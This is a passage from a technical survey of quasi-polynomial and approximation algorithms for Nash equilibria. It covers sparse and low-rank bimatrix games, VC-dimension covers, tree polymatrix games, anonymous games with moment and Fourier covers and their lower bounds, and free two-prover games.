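The case p = 2 has a short proof. The weights that produce μ are probabilities, so we can draw k vectors $v_1,\dots,v_k$ independently according to them. Each difference $v_i-\mu$ has mean zero and expected squared length at most γ². When we expand the squared length of the sum of the differences, the cross terms average to zero, so the expected squared length is at most kγ². Dividing by k² bounds the expected squared distance between the average of the vectors and μ by γ²/k. Some choice of the k vectors does at least as well as this expectation, so k = γ²/ε² vectors are enough to get within ε of μ.

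For larger p the cross terms do not cancel so neatly, and Barman's proof introduces random signs. Draw a second sample $v'_1,\dots,v'_k$ in the same way. Its average has mean μ, and since a norm is convex, the expected distance between the first average and μ is at most the expected distance between the two averages, which is the norm of $\frac1k\sum_i (v_i-v'_i)$. Swapping $v_i$ with $v'_i$ reverses the sign of one term without changing any probabilities, so we may multiply each term by an independent random sign $r_i=\pm1$. By the triangle inequality, the expected distance is then at most

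$$2\,\mathbb{E}\Big\|\frac1k\sum_i r_iv_i\Big\|_p .$$

Khintchine's inequality bounds the expected norm of a sum of vectors with random signs by √p times the square root of the sum of their squared norms. Here that gives $2\sqrt p\,\gamma/\sqrt k$, which equals ε when k = 4pγ²/ε².

Bounding the sampling error in each coordinate separately requires a union bound, which introduces the logarithm of the dimension. This proof bounds the error of the whole vector at once, so the result doesn't depend on the dimension. The result also follows from an older lemma of Bernard Maurey in functional analysis, a connection Barman learned of after circulating a first version. For p = 2, the factor 1/ε² is optimal up to a constant, because approximating the uniform average of many coordinate vectors (each with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere) within ε requires at least 1/(4ε²) of them.

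### When the sum of the payoffs is sparse

Suppose each column of C has at most s non-zero entries, with s at least 4. Then for each of Bob's pure strategies, all but at most s of Alice's lead to a cell where one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. Set p = log s. The entries of C are at most 1 in absolute value, so each column has a p-norm of at most $s^{1/\log s}=2$. By the theorem, some average of 64 log s/ε² columns is within ε/2 of Cy\* in the p-norm, and therefore in every coordinate.

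The algorithm tries every list of that many columns as its vector u and solves one program for each. Barman first states it with a convex program that minimises the p-norm of Cy − u, then notes that a linear program does the job faster. The running time is

$$n^{O(\log s/\varepsilon^2)}.$$

For constant s, this is a PTAS. Since s is at most n, the bound is worse than the general one by at most a constant in the exponent.

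As with the 2003 search, the constants are too large for practical use. At s = 16 and ε = 0.1 the lists have 25,600 columns, so n is raised to the power 25,600. The general bound of $8\ln(2n)/\varepsilon^2$ columns gives shorter lists unless n exceeds about 4 × 10¹³.

The same bound holds if the rows of C are sparse instead of its columns. It also holds if C becomes sparse when A and B are multiplied by positive constants, although the constants then affect the exponent. If A and B are each sparse by columns or by rows, but their sum is not, the algorithm guesses two vectors, one for Ay and one for $x^{T}B$. With an added constraint on the players' total payoff, the algorithm can look for approximate equilibria with high welfare, as the 2003 search can.

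Finding an exact equilibrium remains PPAD-hard even when both payoff tables have a constant number of non-zero entries in every row and column, but approximation in such games is trivial once n is large. If each row of A and each column of B has at most c non-zero entries and both players choose uniformly at random, no deviation can earn more than c/n. Uniform play is therefore an ε-Nash equilibrium when n is at least c/ε. Barman's class is much wider, because it includes games close to zero-sum whose individual tables have no zeros.

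### When the sum has low rank

In *Games of fixed rank*, Kannan and Theobald classified games by the rank of A + B. A game of rank 0 is zero-sum. In a game of rank 1, the total payoff in row i and column j is a product $u_iv_j$, and in a game of rank d it is a sum of d such products. If the total is a sum $u_i+v_j$, the game has the same equilibria as a zero-sum game. Subtracting $v_j$ from Alice's payoffs in column j doesn't affect her choice of row, subtracting $u_i$ from Bob's payoffs in row i doesn't affect his choice of column, and the resulting game is zero-sum. For the same reason, the ranks of A + B and C differ by at most 1, and it makes little difference which we use.

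Even a rank-1 game can have many separate equilibria, whereas the equilibria of a zero-sum game always form one connected set. Kannan and Theobald describe a game in which, before rescaling, Alice receives $2j^2-(i-j)^2$ and Bob $2i^2-(i-j)^2$ when she picks the number i and he picks j. The payoffs add up to 4ij, so the rank is 1. Each player does best by matching the other, and the game has 2n − 1 separate equilibria: n in which both pick the same number, and n − 1 in which both toss a fair coin between the same two neighbouring numbers.

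Kannan and Theobald's algorithm minimises ℓ(x, y) as a quadratic program. When the rank of A + B is fixed, the objective is non-linear in only a fixed number of directions, so a fine grid over those directions is enough. The running time is polynomial in both the input length and 1/ε, which makes the algorithm a fully polynomial-time approximation scheme. Chen and colleagues' theorem makes such a scheme unlikely for general games. Kannan and Theobald also measure the error as a fraction of the largest entry of A + B, so the guarantee becomes stricter as the game gets closer to zero-sum.

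They left open whether an exact equilibrium can be found in polynomial time when the rank is constant. Adsul and colleagues later found a polynomial-time algorithm for rank 1, according to Balcan and Braverman's *Nash Equilibria in Perturbation-Stable Games* (2017). Ruta Mehta proved that the exact problem is PPAD-hard at some larger constant rank, and *A Polynomial-Time Algorithm for 1/3-Approximate Nash Equilibria in Bimatrix Games* (2022) cites her work.

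For approximate equilibria, the rank can grow with n. Alon, Lee and colleagues (2014), in *The Approximate Rank of a Matrix and its Algorithmic Applications*, define the ε-rank of a table as the smallest rank of any table that differs from it by at most ε in every cell. If C has rank d, all the vectors Cy lie in a d-dimensional slice K of the cube of vectors with coordinates between −1 and 1. Comparing volumes shows how many copies of K, shrunk by a factor ε/2, are needed to cover K. Choose as many points of K as possible with no two closer than ε/2 in any coordinate-wise sense, and place a copy of K shrunk by ε/4 around each. These copies don't overlap, and all of them fit inside K enlarged by a factor 1 + ε/4. Their number is therefore at most

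$$\left(1+\frac4\varepsilon\right)^d .$$

At ε = 0.1 and d = 10 this is 41¹⁰, or about 1.3 × 10¹⁶, however many strategies the players have.

To list the cover efficiently, the algorithm uses a lattice construction that Claude Ambrose Rogers published in 1950. The total time is $(1/\varepsilon)^{O(d)}$ times a polynomial in n. Each of the d coordinates takes about log(1/ε) bits to specify, compared with log n bits for each draw in the 2003 search. If d is of order log n, the time is $n^{O(\log(1/\varepsilon))}$, which gives a PTAS whose exponent grows far more slowly than 1/ε² as ε shrinks. If C has high rank but is within ε/2 of a low-rank table, the method needs that low-rank table as part of its input.

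This requirement causes no trouble when C is positive semidefinite, that is, when each entry $C_{ij}$ is the inner product of two vectors $b_i$ and $b_j$ from a single list of n vectors. By the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, projecting the vectors at random into O(log n/ε²) dimensions preserves all n² inner products to within ε with high probability. The projected vectors give the low-rank table, and the running time becomes

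$$n^{O(\log(1/\varepsilon)/\varepsilon^2)} .$$

The number of dimensions still contains log n, but the cost of each no longer does.

### What the logarithm measures

Sparsity and low rank don't imply each other, since a sparse table can have full rank and a table of rank 1 can have no zero entries. The VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, covers both cases. It is the size of the largest *shattered* set of columns, where a set is shattered if one can choose a threshold for each column so that every pattern of "above" and "below" occurs in some row. Shattering v columns takes 2ᵛ different rows, so the VC dimension of an n×n table is at most log n.

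In the cover-number paper, Alon and colleagues prove that averages of O(v/ε²) columns cover the whole convex hull to within ε when the VC dimension is v. An ε-Nash equilibrium then takes time

$$n^{O(v/\varepsilon^2)},$$

with v the VC dimension of C. A table of rank d can't shatter more than d columns. A table with s non-zero entries per column can't shatter more than 1 + log s, because half of the 2ᵛ patterns put a given column on the side of its threshold where zero does not lie, and these patterns need $2^{v-1}$ different rows with non-zero entries in that column. For sparse games the bound therefore matches Barman's. For rank of order log n it gives only quasi-polynomial time, so the separate argument about volumes is still necessary there.

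Covers can't give a PTAS for all games. In almost every n×n table of random ±1 entries, any set of up to 0.98 log n columns is shattered. Take two nearly disjoint sets of 0.49 log n columns each. Some row has +1 throughout the first set and −1 in the rest of the second, so the averages of the two sets differ by almost 2 in that row. No single vector can represent both, even with an error of 0.99. Since there are $n^{\Omega(\log n)}$ such sets that are pairwise nearly disjoint, every cover needs at least that many vectors. Alon and colleagues also give an explicit ±1 table with a quasi-polynomial lower bound for every error below ½. The low-rank method does far worse, with a bound exponential in n for almost all ±1 tables.

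A game with only long covers can still be easy. Suppose a coin toss for each cell decides whether both players receive 1 or both receive 0. Then C is a random ±1 table and has only long covers, but any cell that gives 1 to both players is an equilibrium. Bárány, Vempala and Vetta showed that when all the payoffs are independent and random, the game almost always has an exact equilibrium with very small supports, and that a search finds one in expected polynomial time. Alon and colleagues suggest looking for an algorithm that handles both random games and games with short covers.

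### Conditions on the equilibria

Some algorithms assume properties of a game's equilibria but not of its payoff tables. Daskalakis and Papadimitriou found a PTAS for games with an equilibrium in which no strategy has probability above 1/(δn), for some constant δ. Such an equilibrium uses at least δn strategies, so a search over small supports cannot find it.

A thinly spread x helps because it is insensitive to a few large errors in u. Using u in place of Cy in the formula for ℓ(x, y) gives an error of $x^{T}(Cy-u)$, which is at most the length of x times the length of Cy − u. At the equilibrium, the squared probabilities in x\* sum to at most 1/(δn), so x\* has length at most $1/\sqrt{\delta n}$. The error is therefore at most ε/2 if Cy − u has length at most $(\varepsilon/2)\sqrt{\delta n}$. Since the columns of C have length at most √n, averages of 4/(δε²) columns are enough by the simple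 p = 2 argument, and this number doesn't depend on n. The program must also require the squares of x to sum to at most 1/(δn), which makes it convex instead of linear.

Barman improves the bound by using other values of p, and combines it with sparsity. If no probability exceeds 1/h, the running time is $n^{O(t/\varepsilon^2)}$, where t is the larger of 2 log(s/h) and 2. When h = δn, the exponent depends on log(1/δ) instead of 1/δ.

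Balcan and Braverman study games whose equilibria move little when the payoffs change. They call a game (ε, Δ)-perturbation-stable if, after any change of up to ε in each payoff, every new equilibrium is within Δ of an old one. Distance here means the share of probability that has to move. If such a game has at most $n^{O((\Delta/\varepsilon)^2)}$ equilibria, it has a well-supported ε-Nash equilibrium with supports of size

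$$O\!\left(\frac{\Delta^2\log(1+1/\Delta)}{\varepsilon^2}\,\log n\right).$$

Approximation stability shrinks the factor 1/ε² in the support size but leaves log n in place. If Δ is a constant multiple of ε, the support size is polylogarithmic even for ε as small as 1/√n, and the search takes quasi-polynomial time at an accuracy for which the problem is PPAD-complete in general games. The search can be run without knowing Δ, by trying supports of increasing size until one works. The benefit disappears when Δ reaches the order of $\varepsilon^{1/4}$, because finding an ε-Nash equilibrium in those games is as hard as finding an equilibrium of accuracy about $\varepsilon^{1/4}$ in an arbitrary game.

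### Players on a tree

In a polymatrix game, the m players are the nodes of a network, and each has n strategies. Each player plays a bimatrix game with every neighbour, uses the same strategy in all of these games, and receives the sum of the payoffs. A game on a tree with m players can be described with only about 2mn² numbers, so trying every combination of k-uniform strategies, which takes time $n^{O(mk)}$, takes time exponential in the size of the input.

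*Approximating Nash Equilibria in Tree Polymatrix Games* (Barman, Ligett and Piliouras, 2016) avoids this with dynamic programming. The algorithm chooses a root and lists all k-uniform strategies in a set U, with k of order (log n + log m + log(1/ε))/ε². Some ε-Nash equilibrium uses only strategies from U. Once a parent's strategy is fixed, each child's subtree is a separate problem. Working up from the leaves, the algorithm therefore records, for every parent strategy z and child strategy y in U, whether the players below the child can choose strategies from U so that nobody in the child's subtree can gain more than ε by deviating. Any root strategy that passes the same test for the whole tree extends to an ε-Nash equilibrium of the game.

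Combining a player's children takes the most computation. If a player has fewer than about log n/ε² children, the algorithm searches all combinations of their strategies directly. If a player has more, the algorithm uses the fact that the player's payoffs depend only on the sum of the children's contributions. It solves a linear program in which each child can play an average of its permitted strategies, then draws one permitted strategy per child at random. When there are many children, each has little influence on the sum. If the player has D children and the payoffs on each edge are at most $\varepsilon/(2\sqrt{6D\log n})$, a concentration inequality shows that a given strategy's payoff shifts by more than ε/4 with probability at most 2/n³. The algorithm needs at most two attempts on average.

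The expected running time is

$$n^{O\left(\log n\,(\log n+\log m+\log(1/\varepsilon))/\varepsilon^4\right)} ,$$

provided that each player's payoffs are scaled so that no single edge dominates. If every player has a bounded number of neighbours, it falls to $n^{O((\log n+\log m)/\varepsilon^2)}$, which for two players is the bound of the 2003 search. If n is constant, it is polynomial in m for fixed ε. Ortiz and Irfan (2016), in *FPTAS for Mixed-Strategy Nash Equilibria in Tree Graphical Games and Their Generalizations*, went further and gave a fully polynomial scheme for a constant number of strategies. The tree shape is essential, because Rubinstein proved that some constant ε is already hard on networks with cycles, even with two strategies per player and a bounded number of neighbours.

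In the more general graphical games, a player's payoff depends on the joint choices of a neighbourhood of g players, including the player, and need not be a sum over edges. For two strategies per player, Kearns, Littman and Singh (2001) gave an algorithm that rounds every probability to a grid with O(2ᵍ/ε) steps and passes tables up the tree in the same way. *On Sparse Discretization for Graphical Games* (Ortiz, 2014) shows that with only O(g/ε) steps, every exact equilibrium has a nearby grid point that is an ε-Nash equilibrium. For fixed ε, this reduces the running time per player from about $2^{g^2}$ to about $g^g$. Since the payoff tables have about m2ᵍ entries, the new bound is quasi-polynomial in the input size.

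A grid needs a number of steps proportional to only 1/ε, but it includes a separate probability for every strategy, so the number of grid points is exponential in n. It therefore suits games with many players and few strategies each. Random sampling keeps only a few strategies, so it suits two-player games with large n.

In the table, C is A + B with 1 subtracted from every entry. Each running time for a bimatrix game omits a factor polynomial in n.

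| Class of games | What the algorithm enumerates | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| All bimatrix games | Pairs of k-uniform strategies | $n^{O(\log n/\varepsilon^2)}$ |
| C has at most s non-zero entries per column | Averages of O(log s/ε²) columns of C | $n^{O(\log s/\varepsilon^2)}$ |
| C has VC dimension v | Averages of O(v/ε²) columns of C | $n^{O(v/\varepsilon^2)}$ |
| A + B has constant rank | Grid points in a constant number of dimensions | Polynomial in the input size and 1/ε |
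| C is within ε/2 of a known table of rank d | Cover of a d-dimensional body | $(1/\varepsilon)^{O(d)}$ |
| C is positive semidefinite | Cover in O(log n/ε²) dimensions | $n^{O(\log(1/\varepsilon)/\varepsilon^2)}$ |
| Some equilibrium has no probability above 1/h | Averages of O(t/ε²) columns of C, t = max(2 log(s/h), 2) | $n^{O(t/\varepsilon^2)}$ |
| (ε, Δ)-perturbation-stable, with few equilibria | Pairs of strategies with small supports | $n^{O(\Delta^2\log(1+1/\Delta)\log n/\varepsilon^2)}$ |
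| Tree polymatrix games with m players and bounded degree | Pairs of k-uniform strategies for each edge | $n^{O((\log n+\log m)/\varepsilon^2)}$ |
| Tree graphical games with m players, two strategies each and neighbourhoods of size g | Probabilities on a grid with O(g/ε) steps | $m\,g^{O(g)}$ for fixed ε |

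## Anonymous games and the exponent log²(1/ε)

In an anonymous game, m players choose from the same n strategies, and each player's payoff depends only on their own choice and on how many others chose each strategy. *On the Limits of Anonymity in Equilibrium Computation* (Liu, 2026) gives the example of commuters choosing between the same routes. Each cares only about how many other commuters take each route, but they may value travel time differently, so each has their own payoff table.

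Suppose each player has two strategies, "yes" and "no". A player's table then lists one payoff for each strategy and each possible number of other players who choose "yes", from 0 to m − 1. The whole game takes only 2m² numbers, whereas a general game with m players and two strategies each takes $m2^m$. As with games on trees, trying every combination of k-uniform strategies is far too slow for so short an input.

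Constantinos Daskalakis and Christos Papadimitriou gave the first approximation scheme for the two-strategy case in *Computing Equilibria in Anonymous Games* (2007), with running time $m^{O(1/\varepsilon^2)}$. In *On Oblivious PTAS's for Nash Equilibrium* (2011) they reduced it to

$$\mathrm{poly}(m)\cdot(1/\varepsilon)^{O(\log^2(1/\varepsilon))}.$$

Here ε no longer affects the power of m, and the time is quasi-polynomial in 1/ε.

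### Covering the possible counts

Let $p_i$ be the probability that player i says yes. The players randomise independently, so the number of yeses is a sum of independent 0/1 variables. A player's expected payoff from each action depends on the other players only through the distribution of their number of yeses. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. Since payoffs lie between 0 and 1, replacing the distribution of the others' yeses with one at distance δ changes a player's expected payoffs by at most δ. The search can therefore run over a cover, a set of distributions that includes one within distance ε of the distribution of every possible sum.

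Daskalakis and Papadimitriou (2013), in *Sparse Covers for Sums of Indicators*, constructed a cover of size

$$m^2+m\cdot(1/\varepsilon)^{O(\log^2(1/\varepsilon))}.$$

The first step is to round the probabilities. For any whole number r, every sum is within 41/r of a sum of one of two kinds. In the first kind, some players say yes with the same probability, a multiple of 1/m, and the rest always say no, so there are at most m² such sums. This kind is needed when more than r³ players randomise, because the sum then varies so much that it closely resembles a binomial distribution. In the second kind, at most r³ players randomise, with probabilities that are multiples of 1/r², and each of the others always says yes or always says no.

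Even when few players randomise, there are too many sums to list. Each sum depends on how many players use each of about r² permitted probabilities, which gives up to $r^{3r^2}$ possibilities, or $(1/\varepsilon)^{O(1/\varepsilon^2)}$. Many of these sums have almost the same distribution, and we can identify them by comparing moments.

### Why a few moments are enough

The t-th moment of a count is the average of its t-th power. Two counts have the same first d moments exactly when the power sums $p_1^t+\dots+p_m^t$ of the players' probabilities of saying yes agree for t = 1, …, d. Matching only the average can still leave the distributions far apart. If two players each say yes with probability ½, the number of yeses is 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities ¼, ½ and ¼. If one always says yes and the other never does, the number is always 1. Both averages are 1, but the distributions are at distance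 ½.

Three players might say yes with probabilities 0, 1/3 and 5/12, or with probabilities 1/12, 1/6 and 1/2. In both cases the probabilities add up to 3/4 and their squares add up to 41/144.

| Probabilities | 0 yeses | 1 yes | 2 yeses | 3 yeses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1/3, 5/12 | 56/144 | 68/144 | 20/144 | 0 |
| 1/12, 1/6, 1/2 | 55/144 | 71/144 | 17/144 | 1/144 |

The distance is only 1/36. The distribution depends on the sum of the probabilities, the sum of their pairwise products, and the product of all three. The first two power sums fix the first two of these quantities, so only the product can differ. It is 0 in one case and 1/144 in the other.

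Daskalakis and Papadimitriou prove that this works for any number of players. If no probability exceeds ½ and the first d power sums agree, the distance is at most

$$13\,(d+1)^{1/4}\,2^{-(d+1)/2}.$$

Their proof expands the distribution around a binomial one. The first d power sums determine the first d + 1 terms of the expansion, and the remaining terms shrink exponentially. Matching 16 power sums guarantees a distance below 0.1, and matching 22 guarantees one below 0.01. The same bound holds when every probability is at least ½, so the cover treats small and large probabilities separately.

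It is now enough to keep one sum for each combination of power sums. A permitted probability is a multiple of 1/r², so its t-th power is a multiple of $1/r^{2t}$. Adding up at most r³ such powers gives a number no larger than r³, so the t-th power sum has at most $r^{2t+3}$ possible values. The number of combinations is at most

$$\prod_{t=1}^{d} r^{2t+3}=r^{\,d^2+4d}.$$

With r = O(1/ε) and d = O(log(1/ε)), this is $(1/\varepsilon)^{O(\log^2(1/\varepsilon))}$. One logarithm in the exponent comes from the number of power sums and the other from the precision of each, since the last ones have $(1/\varepsilon)^{O(\log(1/\varepsilon))}$ possible values. The factor m in the cover's size counts the players who always say yes.

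The hidden constants are large. For a cover of accuracy 0.2, the proof uses r = 410 and d = 18, and the bound for the probabilities up to ½ alone is $410^{396}$.

### Turning a distribution into an equilibrium

A distribution of counts doesn't specify who plays what, and the players' payoffs differ. The 2011 algorithm, Moment Search, therefore works in three steps when few players randomise:

1. Guess how many players are certain of each answer, how many randomise with probabilities up to ½ and how many with larger ones, and guess the first d power sums of each of the two randomising groups.
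2. For each player and each permitted probability p, subtract the powers of p from the guessed power sums. The remainder describes the other players closely enough to estimate this player's payoffs. Keep p if the player could gain at most 3ε/4 by deviating.
3. Go through the players one at a time, recording which partial power sums their permitted probabilities can produce, until an assignment matches the guess.

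Some ε/2-Nash equilibrium uses only permitted probabilities, and replacing the true distribution with one with the same moments changes a player's possible gain by at most ε/4. That equilibrium therefore passes the test in step 2, and any assignment that passes is an ε-Nash equilibrium. A separate exhaustive search handles the case where many players randomise with the same probability.

Step 2 uses the payoffs to choose candidates, whereas the 2003 search for bimatrix games only tests a fixed list of candidates against the payoffs. Daskalakis and Papadimitriou show that in games where payoffs depend on separate counts for three types of player, an algorithm that only tests a fixed list and runs in time polynomial in m must take time exponential in $(1/\varepsilon)^{1/3}$.

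### From a cube to a square

Written as a power of two, $(1/\varepsilon)^{\log^2(1/\varepsilon)}$ is $2^{\log^3(1/\varepsilon)}$, with a cube in the exponent. Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart (2015), in *Optimal Learning via the Fourier Transform*, removed one logarithm, reducing the cover to

$$m\cdot(1/\varepsilon)^{O(\log(1/\varepsilon))}=m\cdot2^{O(\log^2(1/\varepsilon))}$$

and the time for finding an equilibrium to poly(m) times the same function of ε. At ε = 0.01, taking the hidden constants as 1, that function falls from about $10^{88}$ to about $2\times10^{13}$.

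The Fourier transform of a sum of independent variables is the product of their transforms, so its logarithm is the sum of their logarithms. Diakonikolas and colleagues approximate this logarithm by a low-degree polynomial and record its coefficients only approximately. Their cover uses about log(1/ε) coefficients with about log(1/ε) bits each, whereas the older cover records exact power sums, which take up to order log²(1/ε) bits each.

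They also prove that every cover has size at least $m\cdot(1/\varepsilon)^{\Omega(\log(1/\varepsilon))}$. With about log(1/ε) players and suitably chosen probabilities, a slight change to any one player's probability moves the distribution in its own direction, so the probabilities act as independent coordinates, each with $(1/\varepsilon)^{\Omega(1)}$ distinguishable settings. Searching through a cover therefore cannot give a fully polynomial scheme.

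This lower bound applies to covers, not to algorithms in general. *Properly Learning Poisson Binomial Distributions in Almost Polynomial Time* (2015), by the same three researchers, gives an algorithm for finding a sum of yes/no variables that fits samples from an unknown one. Searching a cover takes time $(1/\varepsilon)^{\Theta(\log(1/\varepsilon))}$, while their algorithm takes $(1/\varepsilon)^{O(\log\log(1/\varepsilon))}$. The paper shows that $O(\log(1/\varepsilon))$ distinct probabilities are enough, and the algorithm finds them by solving polynomial inequalities. The samples give the algorithm a target to fit, which an equilibrium search lacks.

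### More than two strategies

With n strategies the counts form a vector, and a player's mixed strategy has n − 1 free probabilities. *Discretized Multinomial Distributions and Nash Equilibria in Anonymous Games* (Daskalakis and Papadimitriou, 2008) gave a PTAS for every fixed n, but its running time had a power of 1/ε in the exponent of m. In 2015, two teams removed this power of 1/ε from the exponent.

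Daskalakis, De and colleagues (2015), in *A Size-Free CLT for Poisson Multinomials and its Applications*, proved a central limit theorem whose error doesn't depend on the number of players. Their algorithm splits the players into a group whose counts are nearly Gaussian, for which the averages and covariances are enough, and a small group that it describes in more detail. It takes time

$$m^{O(n^2)}\cdot2^{O(n^{5n}\log^{n+2}(1/\varepsilon))}.$$

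Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart (2015), in *The Fourier Transform of Poisson Multinomial Distributions and its Algorithmic Applications*, obtained

$$(mn)^{O(n^3)}\cdot(1/\varepsilon)^{O\left(n^3\log(n/\varepsilon)/\log\log(n/\varepsilon)\right)^{n-1}}.$$

The extra strategies increase the number of moments to record because the moments now include products of powers of different probabilities. There are roughly $D^{n-1}$ such products of degree up to D in n − 1 probabilities. With D close to log(1/ε), the number of moments grows like the (n − 1)th power of log(1/ε), up to log log factors. The table gives the cover sizes for fixed n, with L = log(1/ε).

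| Strategies | Main tool | Size of the cover | Proven minimum size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Exact power sums | $m^2+m\cdot2^{O(L^3)}$ | – |
| 2 | Fourier transform | $m\cdot2^{O(L^2)}$ | $m\cdot2^{\Omega(L^2)}$ |
| n > 2 | Central limit theorem | $m^{O(n)}\cdot2^{O(L^{n+2})}$ | $m^{n-1}\cdot2^{\tilde\Omega(L^{n-1})}$ |
| n > 2 | Fourier transform | $m^{O(n^2)}\cdot2^{O(L^n/(\log L)^{n-1})}$ | $m^{\Omega(n)}\cdot2^{\Omega(L^n/(\log L)^{n-1})}$ |

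The tilde hides factors of log L. For three strategies, the exponent is L⁵ with the central limit theorem and L³/(log L)² with the Fourier transform. No cover can improve the second exponent by more than a constant factor.

### An error of one over the number of players

For a fixed number of strategies, these algorithms still take only quasi-polynomial time when ε shrinks like a power of 1/m. Daskalakis and colleagues conclude that the problem at such errors is not PPAD-hard unless every problem in PPAD has a quasi-polynomial algorithm. In bimatrix games, by contrast, the problem is already PPAD-complete at error $n^{-c}$. *On the Complexity of Nash Equilibria in Anonymous Games* (Chen, Durfee and Orfanou, 2014) proves PPAD-completeness for anonymous games with seven strategies at exponentially small error.

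Cheng, Diakonikolas and Stewart (2016), in *Playing Anonymous Games using Simple Strategies*, showed that polynomial time is enough for an error of ε = $m^{-c}$ with any fixed c < 1. Some ε-Nash equilibrium has every player use every strategy with probability at least ε/(n − 1), so the variance of the counts is at least of order mε = $m^{1-c}$. Distributions with variance this large are close whenever their moments up to degree (2 + 2c)/(1 − c) nearly agree. This degree does not depend on m, and it is 6 at c = ½ and 38 at c = 0.9.

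They also proved that a polynomial-time algorithm for an error of $m^{-c}$ with any fixed c > 1 would give a fully polynomial scheme. A padding argument explains why the threshold is 1. Suppose we add M dummy players who earn 1 from one strategy and 0 from the others, and subtract them from that strategy's count when computing the real players' payoffs. At an error of $M^{-c}$, each dummy plays another strategy with probability at most $M^{-c}$, so the expected number who do is at most $M^{1-c}$. When c > 1, this tends to zero as M grows, so a polynomial number of dummies makes the real players' error as small as we like. When c ≤ 1, the dummies who deviate can swamp the real players' counts.

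Cheng and colleagues considered it plausible that errors below 1/m require quasi-polynomial time. In October 2026 Liu proved a lower bound at 1/m itself, for additive ε-Nash equilibria that need not be well-supported. With three strategies, every deterministic algorithm needs time

$$m^{\log^{1-o(1)}m}$$

if End-of-Line takes exponential time up to polylogarithmic factors in the exponent, the hypothesis known as ETH for PPAD. According to *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* (2026), reported polylogarithmic savings in the exponent do not directly contradict this hypothesis, because it already allows for them. Under the hypothesis there is no fully polynomial scheme, even if all payoffs are multiples of 1/(4m).

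Liu's reduction stores each variable of a system of q cubic equations in one player's mixed strategy. Payoffs depend on how many other players choose each strategy, not on which players do, so a payoff table cannot single out a player directly. Liu therefore gives each of these players a different reference point, a pair of probabilities for two of the three strategies, and builds payoff tables whose expected value responds to one player's small movement away from their point. Each such table comes from a polynomial that is insensitive to small movements at all the other points. If the points lay on a line, its degree would grow like q. Three strategies leave two free probabilities, so the points can form a grid with about √q rows and √q columns, and a degree of order √q is enough to pick out one row and one column.

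The number of players needed is then $2^{\Theta(\sqrt q\,\log q)}$. An End-of-Line instance of length ℓ gives $q=\ell^{1+o(1)}$ equations, so log m is about √ℓ, and time exponential in ℓ is about $2^{\log^2 m}$. The best upper bound for three strategies at this error is $m^{O((\log m/\log\log m)^2)}$, so the power of log m in the exponent is still uncertain.

Liu proves that finding an approximate equilibrium of an anonymous game with two strategies is PPAD-complete when the error is $2^{-m^c}$, for every fixed rational c > 0. This does not exclude a fully polynomial-time approximation scheme. With three strategies, finding an exact equilibrium is complete for FIXP, the class of problems that ask for exact fixed points of algebraic circuits.

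### Two quasi-polynomial forms

The two-strategy bound and the bound for bimatrix games both have a squared logarithm in the exponent, but of different quantities.

| | Bimatrix game, n strategies each | Anonymous game, m players, two strategies |
|---|---|---|
| Items to guess | O(log n/ε²) strategies per player | About log(1/ε) coefficients |
| Bits per item | log n | About log(1/ε) |
| Running time | $2^{O(\log^2 n/\varepsilon^2)}$ | $\mathrm{poly}(m)\cdot2^{O(\log^2(1/\varepsilon))}$ |
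| Time for fixed ε | Quasi-polynomial | Polynomial |

Matching d moments leaves an error of about $2^{-d/2}$, so the number of moments needed grows only like log(1/ε). The number of random draws in the bimatrix sample grows like 1/ε², with a further factor of log n that remains even when ε is fixed, because each player has n possible deviations. An anonymous game with two strategies has no such factor, because one distribution of counts determines both of a player's expected payoffs, however many players there are.

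## Why the same running time appears for other problems

Daskalakis and Papadimitriou obtained a quasi-polynomial bound for anonymous games and found it "quite intriguing" that such a bound recurs for approximate equilibria. Those two bounds are only loosely similar, but the exact expression $n^{O(\log n/\varepsilon^2)}$ also appears in the running times of algorithms for proof systems, logical constraints and quantum states. Most of these algorithms use the 2003 sampling argument in another setting.

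### The general recipe

The argument for bimatrix games relies on three properties that have nothing to do with games. The unknown is a probability distribution over n items. Only M averages over that distribution matter, each of them an average of numbers between 0 and 1. And an error of ε in every average does little harm. Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound then show that

$$k>\frac{\ln(2M)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

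draws are enough for some sample to preserve all M averages to within ε at once. A search through all lists of k items tests at most

$$n^k=n^{O(\log M/\varepsilon^2)}$$

candidates. Deligkas, Fasoulakis and Markakis (2022), in *A Polynomial-Time Algorithm for 1/2-Well-Supported Nash Equilibria in Bimatrix Games*, state the same rule for any M constraints on a sampled strategy, with an unspecified power of ε.

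The exponent of the running time is a product of two logarithms. The number of draws grows with log M, where M is the number of averages to preserve. At ε = 0.1, preserving one average takes 35 draws, a hundred takes 265, and a million takes 726. The other logarithm comes from naming each draw, which takes log n bits. In a bimatrix game M is of order n, so both logarithms are log n. If M is constant, or if each draw leaves only a constant number of possibilities to try, one logarithm disappears and the search takes polynomial time for fixed ε.

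### Free games

In a two-prover game, a referee named Arthur tests two cooperating players, both named Merlin. Arthur sends a question x from a set X to one Merlin and a question y from a set Y to the other. Without communicating, they answer with a from a set A and b from a set B, and Arthur accepts with probability V(x, y, a, b). The value of the game is the highest probability of acceptance the Merlins can achieve by agreeing on a strategy beforehand. In a *free* game, Arthur draws the two questions independently.

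For example, suppose Arthur tosses two coins and shows one to each Merlin. Each Merlin answers 0 or 1. If both coins are heads, they win by giving different answers, and otherwise they win by giving the same answer. The value of this game is ¾, which they achieve by always answering 0. They can't do better, because to win whenever at least one coin is tails, they must both give the same answer whatever they see, and then they lose when both coins are heads.

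By the PCP theorem, a central result about checking proofs, it is NP-hard to approximate the value of two-prover games in general, even to within a constant. Aaronson, Impagliazzo and Moshkovitz (2014), in *AM with Multiple Merlins*, showed that free games are much easier. If the table has N = |X||Y||A||B| entries, their algorithm estimates the value to within ε in time $N^{O(\log N/\varepsilon^2)}$:

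1. Draw a random set S of ln(6|Y||B|)/ε² questions from X, rounding up.
2. Go through every way of answering the questions in S. For each one, find the other Merlin's best answer to every y in Y, judged by the average over S.
3. Find the first Merlin's best answer to every x in X against that strategy, and compute the value of the resulting pair.
4. Keep the highest value found, W, and output W + ε.

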